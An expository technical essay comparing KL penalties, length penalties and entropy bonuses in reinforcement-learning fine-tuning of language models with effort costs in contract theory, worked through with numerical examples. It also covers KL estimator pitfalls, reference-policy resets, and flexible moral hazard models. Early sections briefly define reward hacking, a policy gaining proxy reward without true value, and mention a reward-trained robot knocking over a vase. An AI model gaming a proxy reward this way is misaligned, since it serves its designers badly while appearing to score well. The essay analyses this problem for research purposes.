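# KL penalties, length penalties and entropy bonuses as incentive costs in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

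## Why reward fine-tuning has no built-in effort cost

In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, a language model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Designers often modify the score before the algorithm uses it. They may subtract from it for drifting away from the starting model (a KL penalty) or for length (a length penalty), or add to it for spreading probability across several answers (an entropy bonus). On paper, these adjustments look much like the effort cost in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party should pay another for work it cannot fully observe. Much of what contract theory concludes about pay depends on that cost, including the advice that weak incentives are sometimes best. Unlike a worker, a language model in training has no such cost until a designer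 adds one.

### Training on a reward

A language model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Developers use several methods to turn such a model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate prepared answers, while reinforcement learning gives it feedback on answers it wrote itself. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) draws a similar contrast.

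*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) sets out the standard vocabulary compactly. The model takes a prompt x and produces a response y. The policy, π, is the model seen as a probability distribution, where π(y|x) is the probability of response y given prompt x. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for the whole response. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists several sources for the reward, including human annotations, the result of running code, and a known correct answer. When the reward comes from human judgement, people usually compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer.

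The designer cares about a response's true value, V, which is how good it is by the designer's own aims, and none of these numbers measures it exactly. Nobody can compute V on demand, so training uses a proxy reward, r. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this problem in its set-up, where a true reward function exists but the designer has no access to it, so the policy learns from another one. Reward hacking occurs when the policy gains proxy reward in ways that do not raise true value.

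The simplest algorithms sample some responses, compute their rewards, and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Suppose every response had its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Then the score of response y would change, on average, at the rate π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's current average reward. Probability shifts from responses below the average to those above it. This raises the average, so responses that were once above it can fall below. The process slows over time, but it stops only when all the probability is on the highest-reward response, or on several that tie.

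### The principal and the agent

In contract theory, a principal wants something done and an agent can do it. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe a simple version in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. The agent picks one of several actions. Each action has a cost to the agent and leads with known probabilities to outcomes that are worth different amounts to the principal. The principal sees the outcome but not the action, so a contract sets a payment for each outcome. The agent's payoff is his expected pay minus the cost of his action, and the principal's is the expected value of the outcome minus the agent's expected pay.

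Two restrictions complete the model. The agent can refuse the contract, so it must leave him at least as well off as he would be without it (the participation constraint). Payments also cannot fall below a floor, usually zero (limited liability).

In the running example, an agent chooses among three actions, which cost him 0, 1 and 2. The first is idleness and produces nothing. The second is equally likely to produce an outcome worth 1 or one worth 7. The third produces the better outcome with probability 5/6 and the lesser one otherwise. If the principal pays 1 for the lesser outcome and 3 for the better one, the second action earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after his cost. The third earns him 8/3, or 2/3 after his cost. He therefore chooses the second, although it produces only 4 on average and the third produces 6. The principal's best contract pays nothing for the lesser outcome and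 3 for the better one. The agent is then indifferent between the second and third actions. By the usual convention, he chooses the one she prefers, the third, and she keeps 3.5 on average, compared with 2 under the first contract.

Only the action costs make this contract hard to design. If they were all zero and nothing else changed, the agent would take the third action under the first contract, because 8/3 is more than 2. He would also take it for a payment of 0.001 on the good outcome and nothing on the others, and the principal would keep almost all of the 6.

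Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) traces the conflict between principal and agent to the agent's dislike of effort. A footnote considers the limiting case in which effort is free up to some level and impossible beyond it. The principal can then get the first-best outcome, the one she could have had by watching the agent directly. An effort cost alone does not create the conflict, however. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) names a second crucial ingredient besides the hidden action, either limited liability or a risk-averse agent. Without one of those, the principal could in effect sell the agent the project and let him keep the proceeds.

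### A worker on piece rates

A simple example shows how the cost of effort affects the strength of incentives. A worker earns b for each unit he produces, and producing e units costs him e²/2 in effort, so his payoff is be − e²/2. One more unit of effort earns him b and costs him e, so he stops at e = b. If the rate doubles, so does his output.

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), shows that under any linear pay scheme, the agent works until his marginal cost of effort equals the rate of pay. The less curved the cost function, the more his effort changes when the rate changes. For instance, if effort e costs him ke²/2 and the rate of pay is b, he chooses e = b/k, so his effort grows without limit as k shrinks towards zero.

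Real effort has a ceiling. Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, of his course notes on information economics, confines it to the range from 0 to 1. With that ceiling in place, the worker's choices at three rates of pay are these:

| Cost of effort | b = 0.01 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e²/2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| e²/20 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the size of b does not matter, because any positive rate produces maximum effort and any negative rate would produce zero. The principal can still choose the direction of effort but cannot get a moderate amount of it, so advice to keep incentives weak would be pointless.

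### The policy's position

A policy trained on reward alone is in that bottom row. Its objective is the expected reward, the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over all responses. This is an average of the rewards weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the policy maximises it by putting all the probability on the response with the highest reward.

If a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.20, the policy that maximizes expected reward gives the second response probability 1. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change that policy, and a lead of 0.01 produces the same policy as a lead of 50. This is harmless if the proxy reward ranks the responses correctly. But if the true values of the first two responses are 0.9 and 0.3, the proxy ranks them in the wrong order, and a model that split its answers evenly between them before training would fall from an average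 true value of 0.6 to 0.3.

In a short training run, the scale of the reward can still affect where the policy ends up, because with a fixed step size, rewards ten times as large move it roughly ten times as far per update. This is an effect on speed, and some algorithms remove it. In its original form, Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, divides each response's advantage over the group average by the spread of rewards within the group, so a factor of ten cancels out. Stopping early also limits how far the policy moves, but that limit depends on the learning rate and the number of steps and is not part of the objective.

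Besides an effort cost, reward fine-tuning lacks the contract model's participation constraint and wage bill. A policy cannot refuse the task, and adding a constant to every reward, the equivalent of a salary, does not change the best policy. The designer pays no wage because reward is only a number in a computation. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward model as the contract, the language model as the agent, the response as the outcome, and a cap and floor on the reward as limited liability. Its principal maximises the user's utility without subtracting a wage bill. The only term in the model that resembles an effort cost is a KL penalty, which is there because the training objective includes it.

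Responses consume computing power, but if r takes no account of it, a policy can use twice as much for the same answer at no loss of reward. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, propose modelling an AI agent as maximising its payment minus the cost of carrying out the task, with compute in the role of effort. They acknowledge that this rests partly on conflating AI agents with the companies that provide them. Their preliminary evidence is a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator traced the decline to two design changes, one letting the model decide how long to think and the other setting its default effort to a middle level. This seems better evidence about providers than about policies, since Anthropic both pays for the compute and made the changes. Training might well lead a model to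 save compute as its provider does, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest, but only through the reward or some other choice of the designer's.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

The comparison between rewards and contracts comes mainly from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018). The paper starts from the complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Such a contract would align the agent perfectly, but people can rarely write one because they cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify everything that matters. For example, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

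Reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers overlook things, engineering is expensive, and no known technique can specify or learn some of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should aim to design well despite them. They borrow an example of a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person hired under a contract with the same wording would walk round the vase, because law, reputation and conscience discourage breaking it even though the contract doesn't mention it.

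Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's most relevant caveat is that human agents have their own utility functions and need some inducement to serve anyone else's, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal. In principle, the system therefore shares its designer's goal and needs no inducement. But they add that when the stated reward differs from what the designer really wants, a system can do well on the reward while serving the designer badly. They call such systems "weakly strategic".

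In contract theory, an agent may act against the principal's interests because the contract measures the wrong thing or because the agent dislikes effort. A robot trained on a reward has only the first problem. If it knocks over a vase, it does so because the reward ignores the vase, not because it wants to avoid the effort of a detour. Results from economics that depend only on mismeasurement should therefore carry over to reward design fairly directly, while results that depend on the agent's effort cost need a separate argument. Some results depend on both, including the multitask theory from which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that deliberately weakening a reward can help.

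In the legal study *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that conventional incentive design will govern AI agents well, because they make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The missing effort cost is a separate problem and an easier one to address, because a designer can add a cost to the objective.

### Three charges

The KL penalty deducts β for each nat (a unit of information) of KL divergence between the policy and a fixed reference policy π0, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. This divergence is the average log ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of π0. The length penalty, in its simplest form, deducts λ for each token. The entropy bonus adds α times a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability, so a policy that puts all its probability on one response gets no bonus.

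With a KL penalty, length penalty or entropy bonus in place, the size of the reward matters again, because these terms do not grow with it. It is less clear whether the tradeoffs of contract theory also return. In that theory, weak incentives can be best when performance is poorly measured, and a principal will accept some distortion in the agent's actions to reduce his rent, the part of his pay beyond the minimum needed to make him take part and act as asked. Both results assume that the principal cannot change the agent's cost, whereas the designer can change the coefficients β, λ and α if their effects are unwelcome.

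## The KL penalty: a price on departing from a reference policy

A KL penalty reduces a policy's reward for departing from the reference policy, π0. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to control theory in the mid-2000s, and its use on language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019.

### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt and write π(y) for the probability of response y. The KL divergence of π from π0 is

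KL(π, π0) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π0(y) )

The sum runs over all responses, and the logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. A response that has become twice as likely has a log ratio of 0.69, and one that has become half as likely has −0.69. The total is never negative, even though single terms can be. To see this, let u = π0(y)/π(y). The average of u − 1 over the policy's own responses is at most zero, and log u is never more than u − 1, so the average of log u is also at most zero. The KL divergence is minus that average. It equals zero only when the two policies agree on every response. The order of the policies matters, because KL(π0, π) averages over the reference policy's responses and is usually a different number.

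The designer trains the policy to maximise

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π, π0)

To find the best policy, first write both terms as one sum, Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π0(y))]. Then take out a factor of −β:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution:

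π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

With that substitution, J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimal policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof and notes that the result is old. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, calls π* the "reward-tilted reference".

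The reward minus the charge, r(y) − β · log(π*(y)/π0(y)), is the same for every response at π*. If one response had a higher value, moving probability towards it would raise J, and would also raise the charge on that response until the advantage disappeared. The worker on piece rates similarly stopped when the burden of one more unit of effort equalled the pay for it.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the best response is also the rarest. The best policies at several values of β are these:

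| β | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training (π0) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 1.62 | 1.21 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Training with β = 2 raises the mean reward by 0.27 over the reference policy and adds 0.07 nats of KL divergence. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the mean reward by 0.60 but adds 0.88 nats. At the margin, each additional unit of mean reward requires 1/β nats of divergence, so the same gain in reward requires more divergence as β falls.

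For small departures from π0, the KL penalty closely resembles the worker's cost of effort. If v is the variance of the rewards under π0 (0.44 here), raising the mean reward by a small amount g requires a divergence of about g²/(2v). The penalty is then about βg²/(2v), which is the worker's quadratic cost with g in place of effort. For large departures, the penalty is bounded, while the worker's cost has no upper limit. The divergence from π0 on this prompt can't exceed 2.30 nats, which a policy reaches by always giving the rarest response.

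### What the formula implies

Only the ratio r/β appears in the solution, so the policy responds to reward with a strength of 1/β. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect because Z cancels it. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) makes the same reduction by dividing its objective by the scale of the reward, which leaves a single relative penalty. Two projects that both use a β of 0.05 are therefore not comparable unless their rewards are on the same scale.

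The original form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) divides rewards by their spread, so the effective KL coefficient is β times that spread. When the sampled rewards barely differ, the same nominal β restrains the policy less.

A response with zero probability under π0 keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which studies image generators, shows that when the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, the optimal policy's share of correct outputs is at most e^(1/β) times the base model's. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, which is a loose limit. Language models normally give every token some probability, so in practice responses with zero probability matter less than responses that are very unlikely. If the only correct response has a one-in-a-million chance under π0, its chance under the optimal policy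 reaches 50% only when β falls to about 0.07.

The KL penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference policy π0. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that β "prices movement away from the reference distribution". A worker usually minimizes the cost of effort by doing nothing, but the policy minimizes the KL penalty by doing whatever π0 already does. If π0 writes long, laborious answers, the policy incurs no penalty for continuing to write them and does incur one for switching to short ones. The KL penalty is therefore a cost of change, and it resembles a cost of effort only where π0 already gives low-effort answers.

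### Recovering the reward from the policy

The formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π0(y) ) + β · log Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. At β = 1 in the example, the log ratios for A, B and C are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32, spaced exactly one apart, as the rewards are. Anyone who knows β and both policies' probabilities can therefore recover the reward up to a constant, provided that training reached the optimum. Without β, they can recover only r/β, again up to a constant.

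Direct preference optimization starts from this identity and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the unknown constant, so the difference in their rewards is β times the difference in their log ratios. The method adjusts the policy until those differences fit the human choices. An economist could read the same identity as a wage schedule, the pay that would make a given policy the agent's best choice.

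### The optimum as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret π0 as a prior belief, exp(r/β) as the weight of new evidence and π* as the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of C relative to A are 1 to 7. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, so C ends slightly ahead of A. When β is high, the evidence is weak and the update is small.

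On this view the penalty is part of the definition of the target, which training approximates. Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward alone would be a mistake even with a perfect reward, since nobody wants a language model that can produce only one text. They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework, because reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while divergence-minimising methods outside reinforcement learning work well. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, likewise describe fine-tuning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a pretrained model on an observation, though they are unsure whether this applies to models trained on human feedback.

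Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing β and does not yet explain why reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training on human feedback. The formula for π* produces a similar pattern. In the example, the gain in mean reward divided by the square root of the divergence is 1.01, 1.07 and 1.11 at the three values of β. This may be only part of the explanation, because a model partway through training need not be at the optimum for any β.

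### How training code levies the charge

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from samples. It draws responses from the policy and computes the probability of each sampled token under both the policy and the reference policy. The log ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the code can apply the penalty token by token. It can subtract the penalty from the reward, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or add it to the loss as a separate term, as GRPO does.

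Let ρ be a sampled token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under π0. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes the usual estimators of the KL divergence. The simplest, k1, is log ρ. It is correct on average but negative for any token that the policy makes less likely than π0 does. Another, k3, is log ρ + 1/ρ − 1. It has the same average, is never negative and usually varies less between samples. DeepSeek used k3 for its DeepSeekMath model.

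Both estimators measure the divergence correctly on average, but differentiating them in a loss can give the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Changing the model's parameters changes both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy samples it. Automatic differentiation of an estimate on responses already sampled captures only the change in log ratios. For k1, that part of the gradient averages exactly zero, because raising some probabilities lowers others. Differentiating k1 therefore adds noise to training and, on average, does not penalize departures from the reference policy, however high β is.

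Differentiating k3 yields the gradient of KL(π0, π), the divergence with its arguments swapped. Combined with a reward, this gradient leads to a different policy, π(y) = β · π0(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three responses at β = 1, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51. The mean reward is 1.19, compared with 1.02 under the intended objective, and the divergence is 0.56 nats, about two-thirds more than the intended 0.34. B also becomes rarer than it was under π0, although the intended objective would make it more common.

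Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the consequences by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with four versions of the penalty, at values of β from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
| k1 in the loss | zero | unstable at several values of β |
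| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | that of the swapped divergence, token by token | stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, the larger gain was 16%, on mathematics. The experiments used modest-sized models and one main training task, but the ranking matches the theory, except that k3 in the loss was surprisingly stable.

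*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI, corrects k3 by multiplying each estimate by the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. Right after sampling, this ratio is 1 and leaves the estimate unchanged, but its derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient. The report attributes unstable training to the uncorrected version when a token has become much less likely than under π0. If the token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.001, uncorrected k3 pushes it back up with a weight of 500, whereas the log ratio has a magnitude of only about 6. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator that reduces noise by replacing part of the sampling with exact averages.

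Researchers also disagree about whether to use the correct gradient. An early token affects which tokens follow, so the full gradient includes its effect on all later divergence. A loss computed separately at each token omits this effect, which Tang and Munos count as an error. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, recommend the token-level loss for long chains of reasoning with reliable rewards, where they found that the full gradient did not help. Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, so their results do not settle the question for much longer ones. With the token-level loss, though, the policy is not guaranteed to end up at π*, so the formula is only a rough guide to the effect of β.

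### Setting the price

Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training. As Lambert recounts, they chose a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by at most 2% per update. As a result, runs with different random seeds end at about the same divergence. Later practice has mostly returned to a small constant β, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty.

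The best value of β seems to depend on the task. DeepSeek-AI reports that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none can work better. Shah and colleagues also got better results on mathematics with lower values of β. Both findings fit the idea that there is less reason to keep the policy near π0 when answers can be checked than when a learned reward model scores them, because a learned reward model is more exposed to reward hacking.

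### Moving the reference policy

A designer can also change the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long training runs the KL term can dominate the loss, so that the policy barely changes. To prevent this, the reference policy is periodically replaced with a recent copy of the policy being trained. Zhang and Ba update the reference continuously, setting its parameters to a moving average of the policy's.

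Each reset removes the penalty for departures already made. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if training reaches the optimum in every round, the policy after t rounds is proportional to π0 · exp(t · r/β). Two rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the three-response example, the penalty applies to 0.34 nats in the first round and 0.27 in the second, or 0.61 in total, although the final policy is 1.21 nats from the original. In Bayesian terms, the policy updates twice on the same evidence. With enough rounds, it puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward response, so a penalty with regular resets limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

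Resetting the reference policy lowers the effective β, but Huang and colleagues give one reason why it differs in practice from lowering β directly. They construct a problem in which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet ordinary gradient training first makes that response exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A penalty tied to the original model does not prevent this, because it must be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward. With resets, the penalty can stay strong in every round, and the number of steps grows much more slowly. The construction is a worst case and the guarantees cover simplified algorithms, so it is unclear how often real training runs into this problem.

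The experimental evidence is mixed. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares resets with a fixed reference on summarising Reddit posts, using a stronger reward model as the judge. For a one-billion-parameter model, resets raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78%, and no fixed value of β did as well. The paper attributes this to the long rounds between resets, which settle the policy in regions where the reward model is more accurate. But for one of the four models in that comparison, resets made no real difference (82.0% against 82.5%). On a second task, following general instructions, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty for only one of three model sizes.

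## Contract models in which the agent pays the same cost

Some economic models give the agent a cost much like a policy's KL penalty. In flexible moral hazard models, the agent chooses a whole probability distribution over outcomes, at a cost that depends on the distribution. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) traces this approach to Holmström and Milgrom (1987). It also cites later work by Mattsson and Weibull, and by Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, that bases the cost on the KL divergence between an initial distribution and the one the agent chooses.

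### A condition for every outcome

In older models of hidden action, the agent usually chooses a level of effort, a single number that shifts the probabilities of all outcomes together. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems* (Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes, 2024) lets the agent choose any distribution over a given range of outputs. The agent's payoff is his average utility from the wage minus the cost of the distribution.

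Their simplest case has two outputs, failure and success. The agent chooses the probability of success, p, at a cost c(p), and gets utility m from the wage after a failure. He raises p until the marginal cost, c′(p), equals the extra utility from success, so to induce a given p, the wage for success must give him utility m + c′(p). For example, if the cost is p²/2 and a risk-neutral agent gets nothing for failure, a bonus of 0.3 makes him succeed 30% of the time.

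With more outputs, the condition applies to each of them. If the agent gives output y positive probability, then

u(w(y)) = marginal cost of y + m

where u(w(y)) is his utility from the wage for y. The marginal cost is the rate at which his total cost rises as he moves a little probability onto y. If some output paid more than its marginal cost plus m, he would move probability towards it from the others. The distribution the principal wants therefore determines the whole wage schedule apart from m. Under limited liability, the cheapest m is the lowest one that keeps every wage at or above zero. If wages can be negative but the agent can refuse the contract, the participation constraint sets m.

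### The wages behind a policy

Suppose the agent's cost is β · KL(π, π0). Its derivative with respect to π(y) is β · log(π(y)/π0(y)) + β, and the second term is the same for every response, so m can absorb it. A risk-neutral agent's utility from a wage is the wage itself, and the condition becomes

w(y) = β · log( π(y) / π0(y) ) + m

This is the identity that recovers a reward from a policy, with m in place of β · log Z. A principal could use it to work out what to pay.

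Misumi, Nakamura and Takaoka (2013), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in the Presence of Moral Hazard*, start with the contract and derive the distribution. A firm shares its risk with an investor and can change the probabilities of its returns at a cost equal to the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The firm does best to multiply each original probability by the exponential of its utility from the contract, then divide by the normalizing constant Z. The optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with rewards in place of utilities and β = 1. The firm's payoff is then log Z, so it accepts the contract only if log Z is at least the value of its outside option.

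In the earlier example, with responses A, B and C and β = 1, the best policy gave them probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. A principal could get this policy from an agent whose outside option is worth nothing by setting wages of −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. These average 0.34, which exactly covers the agent's cost, but they require him to pay a fine for A. Limited liability rules out the fine, so every wage rises by 0.68, to 0, 1 and 2. The agent then receives 1.02 on average and keeps 0.68 as rent. In training, the two schedules have the same effect, because adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy.

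Georgiadis and colleagues show that when the cost is smooth, for every distribution there is a contract that implements it. The KL cost is not smooth where a response has zero probability. As a response's probability falls towards zero, its log ratio falls without limit, so finite rewards cannot remove the response completely. They can produce any policy that gives some probability to every response possible under π0.

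### Paying for cost or for evidence

In the theory that goes back to Holmström (1979), the principal pays most for outcomes that are good evidence of effort, which may not be the most valuable ones. Suppose effort changes the probabilities of a poor, a middling and a good outcome from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The good outcome is no evidence of effort, since it is equally likely either way. A principal facing a risk-neutral agent with limited liability would pay only for the middling one.

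Georgiadis and colleagues argue that the logic of rewarding evidence of effort fails when the agent can choose any distribution over outcomes. Such evidence is useful when he can deviate in only a few ways, each with a recognisable effect on the outcomes. If he can move probability between any two outcomes, the wages must make every such move unprofitable. The wage for each outcome therefore reimburses him for the marginal cost of making it more likely, whatever that outcome reveals about his behaviour.

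Under a KL cost, the two principles rank outcomes in the same order. The ratio π(y)/π0(y) measures how much more likely y is under π than under π0, so it is evidence about which one the agent chose. A principal who thought those were the only possibilities and paid according to the evidence would also pay most for the outcomes with the highest ratios. The same is true of the wider family of f-divergences, whose marginal cost always rises with this ratio. The conclusion about evidence therefore changes the explanation of the wages more than their order here.

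A second result, that wages never fall as output rises, does not carry over because it assumes a monotone cost, meaning that moving probability to higher outputs never lowers the cost. Under that assumption, if a low output paid more than a high one, the agent could produce the low one instead, earn more and face no higher cost, so he would never produce the high one. The KL penalty is not monotone. In the three-response example, a policy that always gives A, the worst response, incurs a penalty for 0.36 nats of divergence, while π0, which is better, incurs none.

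Wages can then fall as quality rises. Suppose the principal wants A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. At β = 1 and with a lowest wage of zero, she must pay 0 for A, 1.95 for B and 0.85 for C, although C is the best response. The agent does not replace C with B, because B is already three times as common as under π0, and making it more common would raise his KL cost by more than his expected wage. Georgiadis and colleagues point out that an agent's cost is effectively monotone if he can secretly throw output away for free. A policy under a KL penalty cannot do this for free, because it is also penalized for departing from π0 by writing worse answers.

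### Debt as the best contract

Hébert's *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (2018) studies contracts for raising money. An entrepreneur sells an investor a security that promises part of a project's return x, written S(x), and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. The entrepreneur then chooses the distribution of returns, at a cost that depends on its divergence from a starting distribution. In the benchmark model, the best security is debt, which pays the investor a fixed sum, or the whole return if that is smaller.

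Hébert (2014), the working-paper version under the same title, explains the result through the variance of the security's payments. This variance summarises the welfare lost through lax effort and excessive risk-taking, and debt has the lowest variance of any limited-liability security with the same expected value. If returns of 0, 4 and 8 are equally likely, a half share pays the investor 0, 2 and 4, while a debt of 3 pays 0, 3 and 3. Both pay 2 on average, but the variance is 2.67 for the share and 2 for the debt.

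The KL formulas show why the variance of the security's payments matters. An entrepreneur who kept the whole return x would weight the starting probabilities by exp(x/β), which is efficient. After selling a security that pays S(x), the entrepreneur weights them by exp((x − S(x))/β). The lost surplus is β times the KL divergence of the actual distribution from the efficient one, or roughly Var(S)/(2β) when the payments are small relative to β. A constant payment would lose no surplus, but limited liability prevents the entrepreneur from promising more than the project returns, and debt is as close to constant as that limit allows.

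The result is exact in the benchmark and approximate in many other models, but it depends on the kind of cost. Krähmer (2026), in *Security Design with Flexible Moral Hazard and Limited Liability*, notes that Hébert generally has to require that the investor's payment never falls as the return rises, but does not need this requirement with a KL cost. In Krähmer's own model, which assumes a smooth, monotone cost, many securities can produce the same optimal distribution, and debt is not special.

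In *An analytically solvable principal-agent model*, Mattsson and Weibull (2023) study a principal who pays wages. They assume that merging outcomes with the same pay does not change the agent's cost. The KL cost satisfies this assumption because equally paid outcomes keep the relative probabilities they had under π0. For a group of such costs, the best contract has a closed form. The principal keeps everything up to a threshold, and a sharing rule divides the surplus above it. An agent with logarithmic utility gets a fixed share of the surplus. A risk-neutral agent gets all of it, so the contract is pure debt, with the principal as creditor.

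For a risk-neutral agent with a KL cost, the debt contract follows from comparing what the principal loses and gains by raising the wage for one outcome. Let V(y) be the value of outcome y to the principal and Π her average profit. Raising the wage w(y) slightly costs her π(y) per unit of increase. It also makes y more likely and every other outcome less likely, which gains her π(y) · (V(y) − w(y) − Π)/β per unit. Where the wage is positive, the gain must equal the cost, so V(y) − w(y) = Π + β. She therefore keeps the first Π + β of value, and the agent gets any excess.

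If A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 2 and β = 0.5, the threshold is 1.08. The principal pays 0.92 for C and nothing for A or B. Her average profit is 0.58, compared with 0.40 if she pays nothing and the agent follows π0.

### Brownian output and quadratic effort

In the continuous-time version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, output follows Brownian motion, a path made up of many small, independent random changes. The agent controls the drift a, the average rate at which output grows, but not the volatility σ. Without effort, the drift is zero.

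Over a short time dt, the change in output is normally distributed with mean a · dt and variance σ² · dt. For two normal distributions with equal variance, the KL divergence is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. Here it is a² · dt/(2σ²), and adding up the intervals gives

KL = ∫ a²/(2σ²) dt

If the drift is random, the divergence is the average of this integral. Misumi and colleagues derive a more general form and note that Cvitanić and Zhang used the same quadratic cost in 2007 without connecting it to KL divergence.

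A KL penalty of β per nat is therefore equivalent to a quadratic effort cost of ka²/2 per unit of time, where a is the drift and k = β/σ². An agent who earns b per unit of output chooses a drift of bσ²/β. The quadratic cost is exact for Brownian output, whereas for text it is an approximation for small departures from π0.

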